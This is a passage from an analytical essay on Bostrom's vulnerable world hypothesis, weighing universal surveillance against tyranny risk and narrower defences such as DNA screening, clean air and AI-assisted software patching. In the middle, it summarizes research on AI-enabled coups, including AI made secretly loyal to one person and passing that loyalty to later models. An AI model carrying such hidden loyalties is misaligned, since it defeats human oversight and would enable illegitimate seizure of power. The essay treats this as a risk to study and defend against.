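Arms control can also tolerate small failures. If Russia had a few more warheads than New START allowed, the United States could still retaliate, so inspectors only had to notice violations large enough to matter. Monitoring for sufficiently lethal pathogens can't tolerate small failures, because a single missed release could be catastrophic. New START also bound two governments that had a great deal to lose if they were caught cheating, while the attackers in Bostrom's Type-1 cases have made no promises and may not care about punishment.

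Rivals might combine the two approaches. Each government would watch its own people, keep the recordings at home and let the others check only that its system worked. A foreign government could test the system by sending in agents to stage harmless mock plots and seeing whether the local police caught them. If the police caught all *n* mock plotters, the foreign government could be about 95 per cent confident that the police would miss a share of similar plots smaller than 3 ÷ *n*. Showing with the same confidence that they missed fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 mock plots, all of them caught. The host would have to let thousands of foreign agents practise evading its police, and would have good reason to suspect that some were real spies.

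## The case that the surveillance state is the greater danger

If each government watched its own people and proved to the others that its system worked, rivals might get much of the protection Bostrom wants without a world government. But each government would also know whom its citizens met, what they said at home and which of them opposed it. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that rulers with too much power may be worse than the dangers they promise to remove. The deadliest terrorist attack killed about 3,000 people, while Caplan estimates in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that Maoist China killed about 65 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and the Soviet Union 20 million.

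These figures cover past attackers, but Bostrom is worried about attackers with far better weapons. Even 110 million deaths would be less than 1.5 per cent of the world's present population, well below his 15 per cent threshold for civilizational devastation. A world government could pass that threshold if it killed at the rate of the Khmer Rouge, under whom about a quarter of Cambodians died in three years. But Caplan mainly fears a tyranny that never ends.

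### Why the worst tyrannies ended

A totalitarian government tries to remake its people according to an official ideology, whereas an authoritarian one mostly wants them to obey. Caplan argues that the main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were short-lived largely by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell because he lost a war he could have avoided. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their people starved.

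Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed totalitarian rule. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Caplan thinks these men could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to sacrifice more lives and wealth to them. Totalitarian rule is therefore most vulnerable at succession, because someone who secretly doubts the system may eventually reach the top.

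Senior officials developed these doubts partly because they could see that people abroad were richer and freer. A government can cut off contact with foreigners, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then falls behind in wealth, technology and weapons until its neighbours can overthrow it. If no freer country were left, officials would have nothing to compare their own country with, and the government could stagnate without that danger.

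Surveillance plays a small part in Caplan's account. He thinks that two-way television sets like those in George Orwell's *1984* would help the police find dissidents but probably not make the regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan worries more about technologies that would solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials, genetic screening for obedience, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

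He may underrate what surveillance could do inside the ruling party. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that on the night before he became Soviet leader, he told his wife that the country could not go on living as it was. They were walking in the garden, because they avoided serious conversations indoors, where somebody might be listening. One of Bostrom's "freedom tags" would have recorded every word, and hard-line colleagues with access to the recording could have chosen someone else.

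### Refuge and comparison

A world of several powers lets people escape a bad government and shows those who stay that life could be different. Nearly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Caplan adds that governments have a reason to treat people well when they might otherwise lose workers and capital to other countries.

Bostrom's argument implies that a country sheltering dissidents from surveillance is a security risk, because it could equally shelter someone making a pathogen. An effective surveillance agreement would therefore leave dissidents no country to flee to, even if all 193 members of the United Nations remained formally independent.

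Orwell imagined something similar in *1984*, where three totalitarian states divide the world and are always at war. Caplan thinks this arrangement could last, because all three are equally miserable, so officials in each see nothing better abroad. Their wars also help sustain ideological fervour. The main danger to such a system would be a breakaway country, since every additional country is another place where a reformer might come to power.

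The number of countries affects how long a worldwide tyranny would last. Suppose every government is a tyranny, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of liberalizing in any year. With 193 countries, one would liberalize about every five years on average. With three, the average wait would be over 300 years, and there would be a 74 per cent chance that none liberalized in a century. A single world government would remain a tyranny for a thousand years on average. But if 193 governments used the same software, shared lists of suspects and punished any member that relaxed its controls, they might behave more like three governments, or one.

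But universal surveillance need not make a country totalitarian or poor. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments can often offer reasonable prosperity, so their officials lose little confidence when they travel abroad. Comparison with other countries is therefore a weaker check on a rich surveillance state than it was on the Soviet Union.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance, since 25 per cent of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. He admits that his figures are guesses, but we can use them to test roughly whether unification would be worth the risk.

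On these figures, a single world state adds 24.9 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If such a tyranny would be *r* times as bad as civilizational devastation, unification is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than 24.9 × *r* points. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad, and thinks a black ball more likely than not, could reasonably accept unification. If tyranny is just over four times as bad, the required reduction exceeds 100 points, which is impossible. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

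The test is probably too harsh on a voluntary union, because some of the worlds with only one country would be the result of a tyrant's conquest. Caplan also gives no estimate for many cooperating surveillance states, the arrangement rivals could most plausibly reach. He accepts that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he objects that people have often believed they faced such doom when they did not.

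Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might later become with no free country outside it. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would let rivals catch up too quickly for that.

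### Rulers who need fewer people

In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It knew a great deal about the opposition. But when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not fire on them, and the government collapsed within weeks. The regime depended on people both to collect information and to carry out orders.

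Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence. AI systems could do all these jobs, and their builders could make every copy loyal to one person. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and strikes would achieve little if AI was already doing the strikers' work.

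Matching the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to citizens worldwide would take about 44 million people. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between a million and ten billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each could work almost five times as many hours as an American employee, so about nine million could replace the 44 million, without any informers. The low end of the estimate is well below nine million, and the AI workers would have to be as capable as people. Davidson and colleagues said the AI they had in mind was far beyond the systems of the time.

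They describe several ways a ruler might get such a workforce. A head of state could openly demand that government AI put presidential orders first. Or the army might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without anyone deciding what they should do when the two conflict. The head of an AI company could also make its AI secretly loyal to him and have each generation pass that loyalty on to the next, until the army was using systems that served him.

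War, pandemics and other emergencies would make this easier, because leaders could use emergency powers to introduce AI quickly and with little scrutiny. If governments expanded surveillance to stop a black ball, they would probably do so during such an emergency.

AI could also solve the succession problem. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a ruler could use AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future, perhaps indefinitely. If he controlled only one country, other countries might still intervene. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a treaty against interference could become permanent. Rival governments might well ask for such a treaty in return for letting others check their surveillance systems.

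The obvious reply is to limit the state by law. Davidson and colleagues want rules that require government AI to obey the law and prevent any single person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and outside experts to test the systems for hidden loyalties. AI that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human officials. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, but the next official in line dismissed him.

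Divided control and structured transparency could also help, but only if the people who share control are independent. Suppose five officials must all agree before anyone can search the recordings, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. If a president chooses all five for their loyalty, that chance may be close to 10 per cent.

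Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking over, although they think technical limits and outside oversight would be harder to remove. They designed their proposals mainly for democracies. An autocrat has much less reason to adopt them, and a democracy's safeguards don't protect people in neighboring countries.

### What facial recognition did in China

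In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured how the Chinese government already uses AI for political control. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Within those contracts, they identified purchases by the police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

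Local governments bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some other change, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

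Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Those that had bought more AI later hired fewer police officers, and a larger share of the officers they hired worked at desks. This is modest evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler relies on.

It was harder to tell whether the technology prevented protests, because governments buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest, and found that unrest rose less in places that already had more security AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the cause was local wealth or general enthusiasm for technology. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* notes that the researchers "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest, but they believe it did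 reduce protests.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first security contract in a place with above-average unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Political control in one country can help governments elsewhere obtain surveillance technology, without any agreement between them.

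Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data also ends before November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Police traced some protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. AI surveillance had made protest riskier, but protests could still sway the government.

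### Whether tyranny creates attackers

Universal surveillance might also produce some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the would-be destroyers Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". If surveillance gradually made a society totalitarian, it could create more attackers, and the government would then use them to justify still more surveillance.

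He takes the name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She later works at a secret military base, where she receives a warning from another planet not to reply to its signals. She has come to despise humanity, so she replies and invites an invasion.

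Ćirković cites scholars on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but he offers no data on how many would-be destroyers come from totalitarian countries. Even the novel gives mixed support, because Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

The evidence from real cases is also mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led Al-Qaeda, was tortured in an Egyptian prison in the 1980s, and some who knew him thought it made him more extreme. But he had joined a militant group long before his imprisonment, and Egypt was authoritarian rather than totalitarian. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in democratic Japan. Ćirković defines totalitarianism broadly enough to include ideologies as well as governments, so he might count a sect like Aum as an example. This broad definition makes his claim easier to defend but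 weaker as an objection to surveillance, since a free country can produce such a sect.

The effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of a good surveillance system. If the system catches a share *c* of attackers but multiplies their number by *m*, more of them get through than before only if *m* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − *c*). A system that catches half of them becomes counterproductive if their number more than doubles, while for one that catches 99 per cent, the number would have to rise more than a hundredfold. Oppressive but unreliable surveillance is therefore the worst combination. The danger is also greater if the new attackers are people like Ye, who works inside a secret military base that a government might exempt from monitoring.

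Tyranny can make disasters more likely in another way. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news, because a warning can sound like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A biologist who discovered an easy way to make a pathogen might keep quiet, and the authorities wouldn't know what to look for. But totalitarian rulers can be very effective once they take a problem seriously. Stalin built an atomic bomb remarkably quickly by making it the first priority of the Soviet economy.

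Ćirković concedes that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world. He hopes that opposing totalitarianism and helping extremists abandon their views would at least buy time.

### Who speaks for humanity

In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a policy of "existential security", under which security policy would protect the survival of humanity, much as national security protects a state. He drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something valuable is in mortal danger. Sears wanted governments to treat threats to all of humanity with the same urgency.

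In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Bostrom with making explicit what other writers on these risks had left vague. But they object that humanity cannot give orders, so somebody has to decide what its survival requires. They fear that a global security elite would make these decisions, and that powerful countries would present their own interests as everybody's. Governments have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization, sometimes against people they did not count as fully human.

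The Security Council has already made rules of this kind. In 2004 its fifteen members ordered every country to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Some governments outside the council complained that it was legislating for the whole world. The order was a sensible precaution and far less intrusive than universal surveillance. But the five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, could veto any rule they did not want applied to themselves.

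Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close at hand, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. An emergency caused by an invading army ends when the army leaves. The danger from a black ball that nobody has yet drawn has no such clear end, so exceptional powers against it could last forever. They consider Bostrom's proposal the most dramatic example of where this way of thinking may lead. Ćirković thinks they have partly misunderstood Bostrom, because the measures he suggests grow with the size of the danger. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but the officials who estimate the danger might also run the surveillance system.

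Hobson and Corry's argument is conceptual. They do not examine a case in which a policy of existential security led to oppression, or offer another way to stop someone from releasing a pathogen. In a world without a hegemon, several powers would dispute any one government's claim to speak for humanity. This would give the great powers some protection, but it would give small countries little if the great powers agreed among themselves.

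### Emergencies and what follows them

The economic historian Robert Higgs has described a "ratchet" in which governments grow during a crisis and do not fully shrink back afterwards. He recalled telling journalists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to expect the pattern of earlier crises to repeat, and said that six years later it had, in almost every essential way.

Surveillance can sometimes be rolled back. After 2001 the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later. Legal limits eventually worked, but only because an insider broke his promise of secrecy. If the agency were staffed by loyal AI, there might be no insider willing to do that.

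Higgs's pattern gives some support to Bostrom's reply that frightened governments would impose harsher rule after a catastrophe than careful ones would beforehand. But a milder tyranny that covered the whole world and never ended could do more harm than a harsher one that was limited in reach and duration. Stalin and Mao each ruled for less than thirty years, and their successors relaxed the system.

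Suppose that without early preparation there is a 10 per cent chance that a crisis leads to a tyranny lasting thirty years, for an average of three years. A worldwide surveillance system prepared carefully in advance might have only a 1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, but if that tyranny lasted a thousand years, the average would be ten. Preparation would then increase the average number of years under tyranny even though it made tyranny less likely. The result reverses if one in ten of the crisis tyrannies would also last a thousand years, because their average rises to almost thirteen. Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest if a frightened government could make its rule permanent, which would be much harder while independent countries remained outside its control.

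## The case for protective technology and narrow controls

Governments would have much less reason to watch everyone if attacks did little damage, or if attackers could not get what they needed to make the weapon. Cleaner air in public buildings would slow the spread of a pathogen regardless of who released it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse orders for dangerous viruses without anyone monitoring people's homes. Bostrom thinks such protective technologies and narrow controls would leave too many gaps to protect the world in general, but a surveillance system built by agreement among rival states would have gaps too.

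### Building the defences first

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, may have been among the first to try this approach. They urged rulers not to attack other states and taught threatened cities to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002. He doubted that governments could keep a profitable technology from being invented, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. A vaccine that is ready a year before a new disease appears may prevent an epidemic, but would come too late for many of the victims if it took a year longer.

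In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans. He points out that people have good reason to fit a lock even though it will not stop a determined burglar. He thinks public opposition has probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

Protective technologies are often hard to identify. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance, but Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless someone finds a much better way to design it. The list also included superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because it might speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more. Even a vaccine can serve an aggressor who gives it to his own side before releasing the disease. Nielsen recommends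 that independent people with different views keep reassessing whether a technology still protects more than it threatens.

### Defence without a controller

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, turned the principle into a political programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants faster work on sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software and better ways of judging what is true.

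Buterin was responding to a dispute between people who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible and people who wanted to restrict it. He thought too many plans on both sides meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. A central controller may abuse its position, and anyone who captures it gains everything it controls. An air filter or a secure messaging program works for whoever owns it, so people can adopt it without agreeing on whom to trust.

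He also thinks easy defence leads to better government, since people who can protect themselves do not have to submit to a protector. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he contrasted island powers, which he said were more likely to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. But Britain and Japan, both islands that were hard to invade, conquered large empires.

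Buterin is optimistic partly because later technology has often repaired the damage done by earlier technology, as it did with smog and the ozone layer. Those problems took years or decades to become serious, which gave people time to notice them and respond, but a pathogen that spread worldwide in a few months would not give them that time.

Despite his dislike of central control, he suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that governments might need to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became an immediate danger. Large AI chips would run only while they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would cover every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and spare another's. The scheme would intrude far less on private life than the High-tech Panopticon, but the United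 States and China would still have to agree to build this control into their own chips.

### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks what nature makes possible and discusses "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let someone cause a catastrophe with cheap and ordinary means. Nobody knows of such a recipe, but he gives an example of why that is only mildly reassuring.

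Nielsen describes a hypothetical planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin layer of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers most flames, so the inhabitants have hardly ever seen fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Someone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be easy. Nielsen has only roughly checked the science.

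Nielsen argues that something so destructive could be possible on Earth even if it has never happened by accident, because over billions of years chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. A person who understands the material can create the dangerous arrangement directly.

Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on its surroundings. A virus that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a dropped match is far less dangerous in a city with fireproof walls and a fire brigade. People can therefore make the world less vulnerable by changing what they build. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) allows that some recipes might be "dominant", meaning they would defeat almost any defence. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers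 it implausible. The only protection against a dominant recipe might be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it.

### How societies supply safety

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) treats safety as something institutions can produce more or less of. Companies produce it well when their customers would quickly notice the danger. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, according to Nielsen, because crashes are conspicuous and ruinously expensive for manufacturers and airlines.

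Companies do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on somebody else. Early refrigerators sometimes leaked ammonia and killed people, so manufacturers replaced the ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These were safer for the customer but damaged the ozone layer. The damage took decades to discover, and correcting it required a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen adds that DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and stood to profit from the change. The treaty is therefore a less encouraging precedent than it looks, since most companies don't have that reason to welcome controls.

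Protection against a black ball would mostly benefit strangers, so few customers would pay for it. One remedy is to tax dangerous products. Nielsen considers taxing AI according to the danger it creates, but admits that nobody knows how to set the rate. Three successive American administrations estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at about $50, under $10 and over $200, and carbon is much easier to measure than the hidden dangers of an AI system.

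Nielsen's model for what a society can achieve is fire safety. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including fire-resistant materials, alarms and the cost of meeting building codes. That is over $900 for each American, more than six times the annual price Bostrom imagined for monitoring one person in the Panopticon. Nielsen remarks that nobody tried to prevent fires by making matches that won't start one. He has similar doubts about safeguards built into AI models, which others can remove. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but they acknowledged that further training might undo the precaution.

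Nielsen accepts some surveillance. Smoke alarms, nuclear inspections and aircraft monitoring all depend on noticing trouble early. In 2023 he asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" was possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would both suppress catastrophic acts and protect people's freedom. In 2024 he described this as an idea of last resort, but said that a lasting solution would probably require more and better surveillance. In 2026 he still said that nobody knew how to do it. He wants cryptography and the design of the system to enforce its limits, because a trusted authority is "a single point of failure" and likely to turn authoritarian. He is thus closer to Bostrom than Buterin is, and disagrees with Bostrom mainly about the conditions a system must meet before anyone uses it.

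### Mapping dangers in advance

If some clues to a ball's colour are visible before anyone draws it, people could look for them systematically. Ćirković calls this metatechnological mapping. Researchers would study the range of possible technologies, including ones nobody can yet build, so that governments and scientists had some idea which were dangerous and could avoid them.

Biologists have already done something similar on a small scale. Mirror bacteria would be ordinary bacteria rebuilt from mirror-image molecules. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts how scientists came to fear that immune systems would not recognize them and that they could spread unchecked, killing off many species. Several of those scientists had been working towards mirror life. They published a warning in *Science* and gave up the work without needing police to watch them, although mirror bacteria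 were still far beyond anyone's ability to make at the time.

A complete map would be much harder to make because discoveries that seem only slightly worrying on their own can be dangerous in combination. 1,000 technologies can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. AI might help researchers search these combinations, but it could also help attackers do so.

The map would also be a guide for attackers. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks, published in 1974, prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, though they lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium to build them. If a weapon needed no rare material, merely reporting that an easy method existed might be enough to start people looking for it. Ćirković's cartographers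 would then face the same problem as Szilard in the "easy nukes" story.

### Collapse without an attacker

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that civilization may be in danger even if nobody wants to destroy it. As technology advances, systems for supplying food, power and money become more complex and depend more on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. Manheim suggests that this fragility may be an inevitable result of development, which would make it a special case of Bostrom's hypothesis.

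In July 2024 CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to the software that was meant to protect them from attacks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Suppose a hospital needs 100 separate services, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all 100 will be working only about 90 per cent of the time. Adding an independent backup for each service raises this to 99.99 per cent. But if the backups run the same software as the originals, one bad update can stop both, and the hospital gains almost nothing.

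Stockpiles, spare capacity and a variety of suppliers protect against accidents that policing could not prevent. They cost money every year and look wasteful when nothing goes wrong, so companies tend to underinvest in them. A worldwide surveillance network would also be a complex system on which everyone's safety depended, and Manheim's argument gives a reason to worry about what would happen when it broke down.

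### Stopping a pathogen without finding its maker

Clean air is among the most general defences against an airborne disease, because it works even against one that nobody has identified. Epidemiologists often estimate the benefit with the Wells–Riley equation. If *D* is the average number of infectious doses a person breathes in, the chance of infection is 1 − e⁻ᴰ. Multiplying the supply of clean air by five divides *D* by five.

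Suppose a day in an office with one infected colleague gives *D* = 0.5. The chance of infection is 39 per cent, and five times as much clean air would reduce it to about 10 per cent. If the colleague gave off ten times as much virus, the same improvement would reduce the chance only from 99 to 63 per cent. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would slow the spread of such a disease but not stop it.

The reduction in infections needed to end an epidemic depends on how easily the disease spreads. If each case infects three other people, preventing just over two-thirds of infections is enough to make the outbreak shrink. If each infects fifteen, as with measles, the figure is over 93 per cent. Filters in offices and schools do not prevent infections at home, so they could not achieve this alone.

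Nielsen repeats an observation by the researcher Carl Shulman that high-containment laboratories cost only a small multiple of San Francisco property per square foot, with both very roughly in the range of $1,000. If biological attacks became common, rich countries could therefore afford to make their buildings far safer, but most poor countries could not.

Early detection gives people time to use these defences. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or aircraft waste water and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. This is a kind of surveillance, but it pools samples from thousands of people and does not need to identify any of them. If infections double every three days, a warning two weeks earlier comes when there are about one twenty-fifth as many infections.

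The defences also work better together. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, a single infection would become more than eight billion in 99 days. If cleaner air and masks stretched the doubling time to six days, there would be about 100,000 infections by day 100. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the calculation shows how even a moderately effective filter can prevent many infections before a vaccine arrives.

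### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders aims to stop an attacker before there is anything to detect. Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company online and receive the molecule by post. According to Nielsen, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do about 80 per cent of this work. They have voluntarily agreed to check customers and compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens. If someone without permission orders a close match, members refuse the order and report it to the police.

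The remaining 20 per cent of the market is an obvious gap, and members can also miss dangerous orders. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. The fragments were harmless on their own, but the test showed how unreliable the checks were.

AI makes the screening harder because it can design proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design about 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. Existing screening software missed many of them, but after its makers updated it, it caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Defenders had found the weakness first and mostly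 repaired it, though a determined attacker could keep trying variants until one of the remaining 3 per cent got through.

Screening can also be fairly private. SecureDNA, a research collaboration, built a prototype that checks orders in encrypted form, so the central screening service never learns what the customer is making. Nielsen describes a further proposal to keep encrypted records of past orders. If a new pathogen appeared, investigators could check whether anyone had ordered a matching sequence, and an independent authority would hold the key to identify the customer. This comes close to the structured transparency that Bostrom hopes for, but applies it to a few companies rather than to everyone.

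### Why more investment can favour the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in several kinds of conflict, when both sides invest more, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With few soldiers on each side, an invader can find an unguarded stretch of border. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

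Software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have an independent chance *p* of finding each one. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws he has found and the defender has missed, on average 100*p*(1 − *p*) of them.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
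| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

Better search tools therefore make the program less secure until each side finds half the flaws, and more secure after that. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker still has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one usable flaw. The result also assumes that the two sides search equally hard, that defenders immediately repair the flaws they find, and that nobody adds new ones by writing more code.

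Giving defenders a powerful AI model before attackers can use it is one way to get through the dangerous middle of this table. It works best if both sides would use similar models and find the same flaws, because defenders can then fix those flaws before attackers find them. A head start is much less useful if the two sides find different flaws.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began such an arrangement, called Project Glasswing. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

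Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release later that month. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22. Mozilla concluded that the number of flaws was finite and that defenders could now hope to find them all, which is what Garfinkel and Dafoe would predict.

The same model was also far better than its predecessor at attacking. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When the project began, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found across all the software it examined were still unrepaired. Finding flaws had become quick, but repairs still took time to test and distribute, and hospitals and power companies may run old software for years after a repair is available.

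Most attackers do not need advanced techniques. Amazon reported in February 2026 that one Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The intruders exploited exposed controls and weak passwords, and they usually moved on to an easier target when a network was well defended. AI let people with modest skills attack on a large scale, but ordinary precautions still generally stopped them.

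Defence is harder in biology than in software. Mozilla can copy a repair to millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, whereas installing air filters means visiting every building and vaccination means reaching every person. Nor is there reason to think that biologists could list every dangerous pathogen, as Mozilla hopes to list every flaw in its software. More investment should still help with defences that work against any airborne disease, because at some point the air is clean enough to stop such diseases from spreading.

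### Where the defences run out

Nothing guarantees that a defence will be affordable. Nielsen points out that simple offensive technologies can be very hard to defend against, and he makes a comparison with fire, where a match costs almost nothing and the fire code costs hundreds of billions. Fire safety is still worth the money because one match rarely burns down more than one building, but if a match could burn down a continent, the fire code would have to work every time.

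Almost none of the measures proposed here would work against "easy nukes". No building code would save a city from a nuclear explosion, and there would be no rare material to control. People who favour protective technology are therefore betting that such extreme cases are unlikely, or that the first dangerous discoveries will be ones they can defend against. Neither Bostrom's argument nor their own shows whether they are right about the odds.

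Another weakness of narrow controls, which universal surveillance shares, is that somebody must know what to look for. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader inspecting the Manhattan Project in 1945. The visitor would see that something important was going on, but would have no idea why anyone wanted to separate two kinds of uranium. Similarly, a database of known pathogens is little help against one that nobody has imagined.

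Research on defence can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on defences against anthrax. He died before any trial. Nielsen also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who was alarmed by a well-meaning project to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics, publish their genomes and rank them by the threat they posed.

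The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts backed by some 30 governments, finds the same difficulty in AI. A model that finds software flaws for a defender can find them for an attacker, and tools that help scientists develop treatments may help others develop weapons. The report does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more in cyber security. It also warns that restrictions on harmful uses can hinder defensive ones, so governments cannot avoid the problem just by restricting access to the tools.

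### What one country can do alone

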